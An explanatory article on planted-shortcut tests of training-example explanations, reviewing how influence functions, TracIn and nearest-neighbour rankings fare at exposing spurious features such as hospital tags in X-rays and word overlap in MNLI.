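# Planted-shortcut tests of training-example explanations

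## How training examples explain a prediction, and how a shortcut is planted

A machine-learning classifier learns its behaviour from labelled training examples, so one way to explain a prediction is to show some of the examples behind it. For instance, a user might see the label "cat" alongside the five training photographs that the model treats as most similar to the input, or the five that most influenced the prediction. Such explanations could also help people find faults in a model, since a fault in the training data ought to be visible in the training examples. Planted-shortcut tests check whether this works. The experimenter adds a known fault to the training data, confirms that the model has learned it, and checks whether the explanations reveal it.

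*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the situation that these tests imitate. An engineer receives a trained neural network that a hospital plans to use to detect knee arthritis in X-rays. Some of the X-rays carry a hospital tag, and the engineer doesn't know that the network relies on it for its diagnosis. Measuring the network's accuracy may not reveal the problem, because the tag also predicts the diagnosis in the test X-rays if they come from the same source as the training X-rays. The case is hypothetical, but Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar real one, in which a network for detecting hip fractures turned out to rely on the type of scanner.

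The tag is a shortcut, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Many papers call this a "spurious correlation" or "spurious signal". No formula determines what counts as a real connection, and Adebayo and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the domain. For example, snow in the background is a shortcut for a model that should recognise wolves, but a valid clue for one that should guess where a photograph was taken.

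A heatmap, the more familiar kind of explanation, colours the pixels or words of an input by how much they mattered to the prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, object that a heatmap may show which parts of the input mattered without showing why. Training examples could show why, because the model learned from them to rely on those parts.

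The query is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain. A training-point ranking orders the training examples by their importance for the prediction on that query. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, give a general recipe, which is to take any function $R$ that assigns a relevance score to a pair of examples, compute it between the query and every training example, and show the user the highest-scoring one. Each new query produces a new ranking, so the X-ray the engineer chooses as her query partly determines what she can learn.

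### Three ways to rank the training data

The simplest ranking uses nearest neighbours. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers. The list at a chosen layer, often the last one before the output, is the input's embedding. Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of input $x$, $x_t$ for the query and $x_i$ for a training example. The two usual scores are

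$$R_{\text{Euclid}}(x_t, x_i) = -\lVert \phi(x_t) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2, \qquad R_{\cos}(x_t, x_i) = \frac{\phi(x_t) \cdot \phi(x_i)}{\lVert \phi(x_t) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert}.$$

The Euclidean score is the negative squared straight-line distance between the embeddings of the query and the training example, so closer examples score higher. The cosine score depends only on the angle between the two embeddings. The two scores can rank examples differently. If the query's embedding is (3, 4), a training example at (4, 3) is about 1.4 away, while one at (6, 8) is 5 away but points in the same direction. The Euclidean score therefore ranks (4, 3) first, while the cosine score ranks (6, 8) first.

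The choice of layer also matters. To check whether a ranking depends on what the network learned, Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training data once with a trained network and once with a randomly initialised one. A score fails the check if the two rankings are nearly the same. Both scores passed with last-layer embeddings, but failed with raw pixels and with the embeddings of all hidden layers joined together. This failure is serious for shortcut detection, because the raw-pixel neighbours of a tagged X-ray may well carry tags even if the network ignores tags entirely.

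Finding nearest neighbours takes little compute. Each training example needs one pass through the network, and the user can store the resulting embedding. Each query then needs one more pass and a comparison with every stored embedding. The resulting list shows which training examples the network represents most like the query. Neither formula refers to the process of training, so a photograph that the network never trained on could rank just as high.

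Influence functions start from a question about training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's predictions would change if a given training example were absent. One could find out by deleting the example and retraining, but doing this for every example means training as many models as there are examples. Koh and Liang instead imagine giving the example a tiny bit of extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective, work out how the trained parameters would shift, and then work out how that shift would change the loss on the query (the loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it is large when the model gives the right label a low probability). The result is

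$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(x_i).$$

Here:

- $\ell(x_t)$ and $\ell(x_i)$ are the model's losses on the query and on the training example, each taken together with its label.
- $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, evaluated at their trained values. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises.
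- $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse.

A model with a single parameter makes this concrete. Suppose the gradient on the query is 3, the gradient on the training example is 4 and the curvature $H$ is 2. Then $I = -3 \times 4 / 2 = -6$. The negative sign means that extra weight on this example would lower the query's loss, so the example helps. Deleting it from a set of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so with 1,000 examples the formula predicts that the query's loss would rise by 6/1,000, or 0.006. Now let the curvature be 0.5 instead. The influence becomes −24, because a flatter loss means that the rest of the training data puts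 up less resistance when the parameter moves. (Signs vary between papers. Han and colleagues flip the sign, so in their experiments a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction.)

Koh and Liang argue that influence functions capture the effect of training much better than nearest neighbours do. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, and found that some training images of a 7 made another 7 harder to recognise, which a ranking by pixel similarity would not show. However, they compared influence functions with similarity between raw pixels, not between the embeddings of a deep network. In the linear case, the formula also gives extra influence to training examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can rank highest. This may partly explain why influence functions did poorly when Hanawa and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked example belongs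 to the class that the model predicted for the query. The influence function scored 0.37 on average, against 0.88 for Euclidean distance and 0.89 for cosine similarity on last-layer embeddings.

Influence functions are slow to compute because of the Hessian. For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, which is a trillion for a million parameters, and computing and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product $H^{-1} \nabla \ell(x_t)$ directly, once per query, and multiplying the result by the gradient of each training example. If the estimate averages $r$ runs of $t$ steps, this takes on the order of $np + rtp$ operations. Even so, Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for a single query, using a language model (BERT) that they had deliberately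 kept small. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, mention reports of several hours per query.

The scores may also be inaccurate, because their derivation assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped (strictly convex) and that training has reached the bottom of the bowl. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption. In a sanity check on BERT, Han and colleagues removed the tenth of the training examples with the most positive scores and retrained. The model's confidence in its predictions fell by 6.0 percent on average in a sentiment task and by 11.6 percent in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a random tenth changed it by −1.7 and +0.1 percent. The scores therefore carry information about large groups of examples, but this result doesn't show that they are right about each one. Hammoudeh and Lowd also relay an analysis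 by Bae and colleagues, who hold that on deep networks the formula estimates something closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions near what they already were, rather than the effect of retraining without it.

Adebayo and colleagues addressed both the computational demands and the accuracy of influence estimates by computing influence on a linear model trained to mimic the original network. The linear model used the network's embeddings, compressed to 1,000 numbers per image, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. Strictly speaking, the resulting ranking explains the linear model rather than the network. As a check, they compared it on 150 queries with the rankings from two other methods. The average rank correlation was 0.88 with representer points, which split a prediction into contributions from the training examples at the network's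 last layer, and 0.76 with TracIn.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the training run that actually took place. In the ideal version, training uses one example at a time. Each step that uses $x_i$ changes the parameters, and so changes the loss on the query. The TracIn score of $x_i$ is the total fall in that loss over all the steps that used $x_i$. Over the whole training set, the scores sum to the total fall in the query's loss. If that loss went from 2.3 at the start of training to 0.1 at the end, TracIn divides the 2.2 among the training examples, with negative shares for those that raised the loss overall.

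Replaying every step would be impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(x_i, x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j \, \nabla \ell_j(x_i) \cdot \nabla \ell_j(x_t).$$

There are $k$ checkpoints, $\eta_j$ is the step size around checkpoint $j$, and $\nabla \ell_j$ is the gradient of the loss evaluated at that checkpoint's parameters. If the two gradients point the same way, their dot product is positive, and a training step on $x_i$ also lowers the loss on $x_t$. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

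The method does not use a Hessian or assume that training has converged. It requires a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, plus storage for the checkpoints. To make this manageable for 1.28 million photographs, Garima and colleagues used three checkpoints and only the final layer of the network. They also note that one can store the training gradients in advance and use ordinary nearest-neighbour search software for the comparison. The checkpoints introduce error, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists as a drawback alongside the benefit of avoiding matrix inversion. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In a small digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the fuller calculation better than the final one did, because gradients become tiny once the model has fitted its data.

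In planted-shortcut tests, it matters whether a method measures the effect of removing a training example or what the example contributed during training. Suppose 500 training X-rays carry the same tag. Deleting one has almost no effect, because the network can learn the same shortcut from the other 499. Garima and colleagues make this objection to influence functions for training sets with copies or near copies, and the tagged images count as near copies here because they share the tag. TracIn would credit each of the 500 with its share. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a group of related examples typically has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. They also cite a finding that summed influence scores tend to underestimate a group's true effect but still rank groups fairly well by that effect, which is mostly what an explanation by example needs.

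### Planting the shortcut

When a shortcut occurs naturally, a failed explanation is hard to interpret. If the top-ranked X-rays show nothing odd, the method may have missed the shortcut, or the network may never have used it. Planting a shortcut removes this ambiguity because the experimenter knows the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags and other marks in X-ray images using the following procedure.

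1. Choose a shortcut and a class for it to mark, such as a hospital tag for hand X-rays of children before puberty.
2. Add the shortcut to the training images of that class and leave the other classes alone.
3. Train a model on the altered data in the ordinary way. Nothing in the training procedure tells the model to use the tag.
4. Confirm that the model relies on the shortcut. Without this step the test would only show what the explanations do when there is a tag in the data, which is a different matter.
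5. Train a comparison model and confirm that it doesn't rely on the shortcut.
6. Produce explanations from both models, for inputs with the shortcut and for inputs without it.
7. Score whether the explanations give the shortcut away. A program can do this by comparing the two models' explanations, or people can look at the explanations and judge whether the model is fit for use.

The comparison model guards against false alarms. If a method gives the same explanation for a model that uses the tag and for one that ignores it, the explanation is not evidence that a model relies on the tag, however prominent the tag is in it.

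Steps 4 and 5 need a number, and Adebayo and colleagues define one that they call the spurious score. Take inputs that don't contain the shortcut and that the model assigns to some class other than the shortcut's class. Add the shortcut to each. The spurious score is the share that switch to the shortcut's class. If $f(x)$ is the model's predicted class, $c$ the shortcut and $j$ the class it marks, the score is

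$$P\big( f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \big).$$

Suppose the model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "before puberty". The experimenter pastes the tag onto all 200, and the model now assigns 180 of them to "before puberty", so its score is 180/200 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a model a shortcut model ("spurious model" in their paper) if it scores above 0.85. They call it normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut they planted, and they give neither label to models in between.

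The score counts only inputs that start out in other classes, because including the rest would make it misleading. Suppose the test set also contains 50 X-rays that the models already assign to "before puberty" with no tag present. A normal model that ignores the tag would leave all 250 predictions unchanged, so its correct score is 0/200 = 0. Counting every image that ends up in the class would give 50/250 = 0.20, and the model would fail the test even though it doesn't rely on the tag.

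Even when computed properly, the score measures only whether adding the tag is enough to change the prediction. A model could score 0.90 and still recognise young hands from the bones when no tag is there. A normal model that passes has been tested only for the shortcuts the experimenter thought to plant, so it might still rely on some other quirk of the images. This possibility is relevant when the explanations of the two models look alike.

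### What it means for an explanation to reveal a shortcut

People often say that a method "detects" shortcuts, and the word can mean at least three things:

- Does the ranking contain evidence of the shortcut?
- Can someone who already suspects the shortcut use the ranking to confirm it?
- Can someone who suspects nothing use the ranking to discover it?

A program can check for the evidence without relying on a person to notice it. The experimenter knows which training images carry the tag, so the program can count the tagged images among the top-ranked ones and compare that count with what chance would produce.

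Confirming a suspected shortcut requires a person who knows what to look for. An engineer who has heard that hospital tags cause trouble can pick a tagged X-ray as her query and check whether the top-ranked training images also have tags. But if the experimenter tagged every training image in the class, any ranking that returns images of that class will return tagged ones, whatever the reason for their rank. A better query, which she would think of only if she already suspected the tags, would be an adult's hand with a tag added. If the model labels it "before puberty" and the explanation consists of tagged children's hands, the tag is the obvious feature that the query and the explanation share.

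The engineer at the start of this section has to discover the shortcut, which is much harder. She has no reason to choose a tagged query. If she picks an untagged X-ray of a child's hand, the ranking will probably return other children's hands, as it would for a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues regard choosing a tagged query as the critical decision, but someone who doesn't know about the tag can make it only by luck. Even if she does choose one, she sees a handful of whole X-rays and has to work out which of their many common features matters. (Training-feature attribution, which highlights the influential part of each training example, is meant to help with this last difficulty.) The explanation also looks reassuring. Hanawa and colleagues say a plausible explanation must at least have a top-ranked example from the query's predicted class, and a shortcut model can meet that requirement.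 They also cite a report that users tend to trust predictions more when shown similar examples than when shown the features that contributed, so a shortcut model can gain users' trust as well.

A good result on one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the next. Tagged examples may fill the top of the ranking, but an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut may never think to look for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues make this point about earlier work, including that of Han and colleagues, in which the explanations exposed a shortcut the researchers already knew about.

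## Two early tests in which the shortcut was known

Two tests from 2020 raised hopes that training examples would expose shortcuts. One involved a shortcut planted in photographs, and the other a shortcut that occurs naturally in a collection of sentence pairs. Both used influence functions, and both sets of researchers knew the shortcut before they looked at any ranking.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo forest

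In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a paper mainly about heatmaps, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used 5,000 photographs of birds and 5,000 of dogs. They replaced the backgrounds so that every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They then trained a small image network to tell birds from dogs on 8,600 of these pictures, 4,300 of each animal.

To confirm that the network had learned the shortcut, they tested it on backgrounds with no animal in them. It labelled 97% of the empty skies "bird" and the empty forests "dog", the same accuracy as on pictures that did contain the animals. The background alone is therefore enough for a prediction. The test doesn't show what the network does when background and animal disagree, as they would with a dog against the sky. (The spurious score, which came two years later, does involve such conflicts.)

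Adebayo and colleagues report the influence result in a few sentences of an appendix. For each of 50 queries with the planted backgrounds, they ranked the training images by influence and looked at the top 1%, which is 86 images. On average, 91% of those images (about 78) were "spurious", with a standard error of 2.4 points.

The paper doesn't define "spurious" here. The word most likely means "has the same background as the query", because every training image had a planted background, and if it meant only "has a planted background", the figure would have been 100% under any ranking. But every picture with a sky is also a picture of a bird, so the number of images that share the query's background is the same as the number that share its class.

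A random ordering would put the query's background in half of the top images, or 43 of 86, which is far below 91%. But the 91% should be compared with the figure for a network that recognises the animals and ignores the backgrounds, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that figure to be high too.

The network ends in a single number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability $p$ that the picture shows a bird. Let the label $y$ be 1 for a bird and 0 for a dog. To keep the algebra short, consider only the weights of the last layer and leave out the Hessian. The gradient of the loss is then $(p - y)\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding, and the influence of a training image $x_i$ on a query $x_t$ depends on

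$$\nabla \ell(x_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_i) = (p_t - y_t)(p_i - y_i)\; \phi(x_t) \cdot \phi(x_i).$$

The layers of this network replace negative values with zero, so the embeddings have no negative entries and $\phi(x_t) \cdot \phi(x_i)$ can't be negative. The sign of the product therefore depends on the other two factors. $p - y$ is negative for a bird, because $p$ is less than 1, and positive for a dog. Two birds or two dogs give a positive product, which means that training on one lowers the loss on the other, while a bird and a dog give a negative product.

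For example, if a bird query has $p = 0.9$, a training bird has $p = 0.8$, a training dog has $p = 0.3$, and both training images are equally similar to the query, with $\phi(x_t) \cdot \phi(x_i) = 5$, then the bird scores $(-0.1)(-0.2)(5) = 0.10$ and the dog scores $(-0.1)(0.3)(5) = -0.15$. A ranking from most helpful to most harmful would put essentially every bird above every dog, and this argument does not depend on the background. The full formula includes the Hessian, which can change some of the signs, so a normal network might score well below 100%, but it could also easily score 91%.

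Measurements on other models don't show what the baseline should be. Hanawa and colleagues tested how often the top-ranked example has the query's predicted class. Influence functions scored 0.37, while the cosine of the angle between the query's gradient and the training example's gradient scored 0.996. The two methods use the same gradients but scale them differently. Scores vary so much between methods that the only way to know what a normal model would have scored in the birds-and-dogs test is to run one.

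Adebayo and colleagues had a suitable network for comparison, with the same design but trained on the unaltered photographs, where it reached 94% accuracy. They report no influence ranking for it. If 91% of its top-ranked images had also been from the same class, the published figure would be no evidence of a shortcut, but if only 55% had been, the figure would be fairly good evidence that the planted backgrounds had changed the ranking.

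Leaving some exceptions in the training data would also have helped. Suppose a tenth of the birds had appeared against bamboo and a tenth of the dogs against sky. The network could still have learned the shortcut, and the 430 birds against bamboo would have let researchers count background and class separately. If dogs against the sky had then ranked above birds against bamboo for a query showing a bird against the sky, the background would have been the obvious explanation.

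The same appendix reports a test on a different fault, in which some training images had the wrong label. The result is easier to interpret because there is a baseline. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training set by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. For 50 mislabelled images, someone working down the list would have had to check 11% of the training set on average (standard error 5.9), compared with about half in a random order. But anyone can see a wrong label by looking at that one image, whereas a shortcut is a pattern across thousands of correctly labelled images.

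Adebayo and colleagues wrote that influence functions "might be effective for model debugging" but that confirming this would take "significant additional empirical assessment". They had more evidence on heatmaps, which highlighted the planted backgrounds, although participants in the paper's 54-person study still didn't firmly reject the faulty model.

### Word overlap in sentence pairs

Han and colleagues studied a shortcut that nobody had planted. It arises in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has 393,000 pairs from ten genres of text.

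McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI only check whether all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Among the training pairs with complete overlap, they counted 2,158 in which the premise entails the hypothesis and 261 in which it doesn't, so a model that always answers "entailment" for such pairs is right 89% of the time. Training on the 261 exceptions may not stop a model from using the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

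To test the suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS. Every hypothesis in it uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The dataset has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. Ten templates cover overlap in general, ten cover hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise, and ten cover hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit within it.

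They tested four models on HANS, including BERT, then among the best language models for the task. All four almost always answered correctly when the right answer was "entailment". When it wasn't, most accuracies were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on some templates, but it scored 0% on pairs that merely swap the subject and the object. HANS thus shows that a model behaves as if it relied on a natural shortcut, roughly as the confirmation step does for a planted one.

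Han and colleagues asked whether influence functions would show the same reliance for a single prediction. They trained a BERT model on 10,000 random MNLI pairs, adjusting only the output layer and the last four of its twelve layers. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one answer, leaving "entailment" as the other. The model reached 84.6% accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. They used 30 HANS pairs as queries, one from each template.

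One of these queries has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered "entailment". The training pairs that most supported this answer included one in which both sentences read "Because you're having fun" and another that matched "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Neither involves the change from passive to active voice that makes the answer correct, but both have high overlap between their two sentences, as the query does. The training pairs that most opposed the answer also had high overlap. Han and colleagues concluded that the model might be relying on overlap even though its answer was correct.

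### Checking the ranking by removing examples

That conclusion depends on the influence scores being accurate, which is doubtful for a deep network like BERT. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that their accuracy varied from query to query.

The removal check by Han and colleagues addresses this doubt. Deleting the most supportive tenth of the training pairs cut the model's confidence by an average of 11.62% over five random starting points, while deleting a random tenth hardly changed it. Deleting the tenth with the most negative influence raised confidence by 2.01%. That is the expected direction, but the rise is only about twice the 1.01% from deleting the tenth with scores closest to zero, which should have changed almost nothing.

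The check covers 1,000 training pairs at a time, whereas a user would see perhaps five. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) followed up with smaller groups in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, also using BERT and 10,000 MNLI pairs. To save time, they calculated influence for the last layer only. Removing the 500 most influential pairs lowered the predicted probability by 0.407 on average, against 0.029 for 500 random pairs. But removing the top 50 lowered it by only 0.042, about the same as the 0.039 for 50 random pairs. The remaining pairs may have taught the model the same things, but that can't fully explain the small drop, because removing the 50 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance lowered the probability by 0.102. The scores seem to identify an important large group without reliably ranking its most important members first.

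Even a perfect result on this check would show only that the top-ranked pairs matter to the prediction, not whether they matter for a good reason or because of overlap.

### Measuring overlap in the ranking

To go beyond reading a few examples, Han and colleagues compared influence with overlap across the whole training set. For one query, let $s_i$ be the influence score of training pair $i$, measured in standard deviations from the average score, and let $o_i$ be its overlap rate. They fitted a curve of the form

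$$o_i \approx a + b\,s_i + c\,s_i^2.$$

A positive $c$ means that the curve is U-shaped, with high overlap among both the strongly supporting and the strongly opposing pairs. Both ends matter because a high-overlap pair with the answer "non-entailment" also affects how the model treats overlap, but in the opposite direction. If overlap were unrelated to influence, $c$ would be about zero.

| Queries | Average $c$ for overlap |
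|---|---|
| HANS pairs that the model labelled "entailment" | 0.00328 |
| HANS pairs that the model labelled "non-entailment" | 0.00330 |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.00065 |

These coefficients look tiny because they multiply a squared term, so the pattern comes from the extremes of the ranking. With overlap written as a share between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 0.00328 adds about 0.01 to the expected overlap of a training pair two standard deviations from the average, and about 0.33 to that of a pair ten standard deviations away.

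The first two rows are nearly identical, but if the shortcut leads to the answer "entailment", we would expect its trace to be weaker when the model gave the other answer. Han and colleagues take the similarity to mean that the model still recognised the overlap in those cases. If so, the coefficient doesn't distinguish predictions that followed the shortcut from predictions that went against it. It might also be high for a model that handles overlap properly, since such a model would have to use high-overlap pairs to learn when overlap signals entailment and when it doesn't. A comparison with a normal model would have helped here too, and it was feasible, because McCoy and colleagues had shown that adding HANS-like pairs to the training data makes the problem less severe.

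A further experiment gives better evidence that the coefficient reflects a real effect. Han and colleagues took the HANS pairs in which the premise does entail the hypothesis and added "not" to the hypothesis, which makes the right answer "non-entailment". The average coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation, calculated the same way, rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The model and training data were the same throughout, so the change must come from the query. High-overlap training pairs therefore do not rank high for every query.

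Still, the pattern may depend on how one measures it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from HANS, kept those that their model wrongly labelled "entailment", and calculated the average overlap in the ten top-ranked training pairs. Random training pairs had an overlap of 0.40. The influence function and a ranking by the dot product of the embeddings both gave 0.44, hardly more than random. Nearest neighbours gave 0.57 by Euclidean distance and 0.56 by cosine similarity. They found that a few high-loss training pairs tend to dominate influence rankings whatever the query, and dividing out the size of the gradients raised the influence function's figure to 0.56.

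As a partial substitute for a normal model, they also ranked the training pairs with embeddings from sentence-BERT, a ready-made language model that they had not tuned on their own data. The overlap was 0.39 to 0.41, about the same as for random pairs, so the higher overlap in the Euclidean and cosine rankings probably comes from how they trained their own model for the task. Researchers also used HANS to test later methods for explaining text classifiers.

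### Why these are tests of confirmation

In both studies, the researchers relied on knowing the shortcut to choose queries that contained it, which were pictures with the planted backgrounds and sentence pairs with complete overlap. They also relied on it to choose which property of the top-ranked examples to count. Someone who didn't suspect a shortcut would have had to guess at both choices, and sentence pairs have many properties one could count, such as length, genre or the presence of a particular word.

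Reading the examples might not reveal the shortcut, because an overlap of 0.56 instead of 0.40 is clear in an average over many queries but easy to miss in ten sentence pairs. Even in the query about the manager and the secretary, Han and colleagues noticed a second possible shortcut besides overlap, since some of the influential pairs also reversed the order of phrases between the two sentences. They pursued overlap, which McCoy and colleagues had already identified as the likely shortcut.

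The coefficient was only about a fifth as large for the 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, which come closest to the queries an unsuspecting user would choose. Han and colleagues infer that the model relies less on overlap for ordinary text. If they are right, a user who starts from ordinary text has less evidence of the shortcut to find, and may approve a model that fails badly on HANS.

Han and colleagues warn that finding a shortcut in the most influential examples is "necessary" but not "sufficient" for concluding that the model used it. They suggest checking a larger set of possible shortcuts, but someone would still have to think of the right one. Adebayo and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 with tests in which the user doesn't know the shortcut. They also included normal models, which the birds-and-dogs result had lacked.

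## Hospital tags, stripes and blur planted in X-ray images

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment that used queries both with and without the shortcut. A user who didn't suspect a shortcut would most likely pick queries without it.

Adebayo and colleagues' main dataset contains X-rays of children's hands from the Radiological Society of North America's 2017 competition. It has 12,282 images for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing. The model sorts each hand into one of five stages: infancy, before puberty, early or middle puberty, late puberty, and after puberty. They also used knee X-rays (5,778 for training), which the model grades from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

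They planted three shortcuts: a small hospital tag with the letters MGH, a distinctive pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur that softens the image background. They class the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible, presumably because someone who isn't looking for a blurred background would miss it. Each shortcut marks a single class, which is "before puberty" in the main results for the hands and grade 2 for the knees.

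Adebayo and colleagues used two networks, a small one with six layers and the widely used ResNet-50, which has 50. For each condition, they trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results. With cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.1 on the spurious score, the experiment compares models that rely heavily on a shortcut with models that hardly use it. Explanations would probably be harder to interpret for a model that relies on the shortcut moderately.

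### Three comparisons of explanations

Adebayo and colleagues define three measures. Each one compares two explanations and scores how similar they are.

| Measure | Explanations compared | Result for a good method |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Shortcut model on a query with the shortcut; the ideal explanation | Similar |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut model and normal model, both on a query without the shortcut | Different |
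| False alarm | Shortcut model and normal model, both on a query with the shortcut | Different |

When the hospital tag is the shortcut, known-signal detection represents a user who suspects the tag and queries a tagged X-ray. The ideal explanation points only to the tag.

Cause for concern represents a user who suspects nothing and has only untagged X-rays. If a shortcut model would give her the same explanations as a normal one, she can't tell from them that anything is wrong. (The name is confusing, because a high score means that the explanations give her no cause for concern.)

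The false alarm measure uses tagged X-rays again, but with both models. A high score means that a user may reject a sound model.

The similarity measure depends on the kind of explanation. For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used a standard index of how alike two images look. Unrelated images score close to 0, and a score above 0.75 counts as high. On hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on known-signal detection for the tag, but 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which audits a model by comparing heatmaps from three models, also reports different results for signals in one place and signals spread across the image.

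The experimenter knows which pixels she changed, so she can easily draw the ideal heatmap. An ideal ranking of training examples is harder to define, because each example is a whole X-ray that contains a hand as well as a tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared a simpler quantity for rankings.

### The identical class metric

The identical class metric is the share of the top-ranked training examples that belong to the query's true class. If $T_k(x_t)$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked examples for query $x_t$, and $y_t$ and $y_i$ are the true class of the query and the label of training example $i$, then

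$$\text{ICM}(x_t) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in T_k(x_t)} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = y_t\,],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the classes match and 0 if they don't. For a hand in late puberty, if 8 of the 10 top-ranked images also show late puberty, the metric is 0.8.

The metric adapts the class check by Hanawa and colleagues, which looked only at the single top-ranked example and used the predicted class.

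Changing from the predicted class to the true class affects the score when the model is wrong. For example, a shortcut model might label a hand in late puberty with an added tag as "before puberty". If the ten top-ranked images are all tagged hands from before puberty, the score is 1 when based on the predicted class and 0 when based on the true class. The true-class score reveals a problem in this case, but only if the query's true class is known.

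Each query gives one value of the metric, so a set of queries gives each model a distribution of values. Adebayo and colleagues compared these distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test computes the share of queries at or below it under each model, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. For instance, if 30% of queries score 0.5 or less under one model and 50% do under the other, the difference at 0.5 is 0.2. If a largest difference of at least the observed size would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical.

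### Results for influence rankings

Adebayo and colleagues found that when the query contained the shortcut, images with the shortcut made up a larger share of the top-ranked training examples in shortcut models. This held for the tag, the stripes and the blur, so the test for known-signal detection rejected the hypothesis that the distributions were identical.

The result for the blur is notable because the heatmaps did so badly there. A ranking only has to bring blurred images to the top, without locating the blur within them. But a user would have to notice the blur herself, whereas Adebayo and colleagues already knew which images had it.

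On queries without the shortcut, the test did not distinguish the shortcut models from the normal ones. A user who looks only at ordinary X-rays would therefore get about the same proportion of same-class examples from either kind of model.

The identical class metric also improved in the shortcut models, and Adebayo and colleagues found the same improvement with the small network on knee X-rays. They warn that this "might provide illusory confidence in a spurious model". Someone who used the metric to choose between two models could easily choose the one that relies on the tag.

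It is unclear how far the rise in tagged images and the improvement in the metric are separate findings. In the example Adebayo and colleagues give of their procedure, they paste the tag onto every training image from before puberty. Tag and class, which correspond to background and class in the birds-and-dogs test, therefore can't be counted separately. If the normal models were trained on the original X-rays, as the procedure suggests, their training sets contain no tagged images, and the models can be compared only by how many images from before puberty rank highly for each model.

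The false-alarm result is harder to interpret. On queries with the shortcut, the test again failed to distinguish normal models from shortcut models. This is a bad result by the measure's definition, because a normal model's ranking for a tagged query resembles a shortcut model's. It also seems to conflict with the claim that tagged images rise in the rankings of shortcut models. Perhaps the known-signal comparison used a different baseline, such as normal models on untagged queries, but the paper doesn't say what served as the ideal explanation for a ranking.

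Adebayo and colleagues don't discuss the false-alarm result for influence. They discuss the same outcome for TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept the user has chosen, such as "hospital tag". They take it as a sign that TCAV is less prone to false alarms, but the definition implies the opposite. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a user with a tagged query could tell a shortcut model from a normal one by applying the identical class metric to influence rankings.

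### Why the choice of query matters

A small invented example shows how a ranking can reveal the shortcut for one query but not for another. It uses nearest neighbours because their distances are easy to check by hand.

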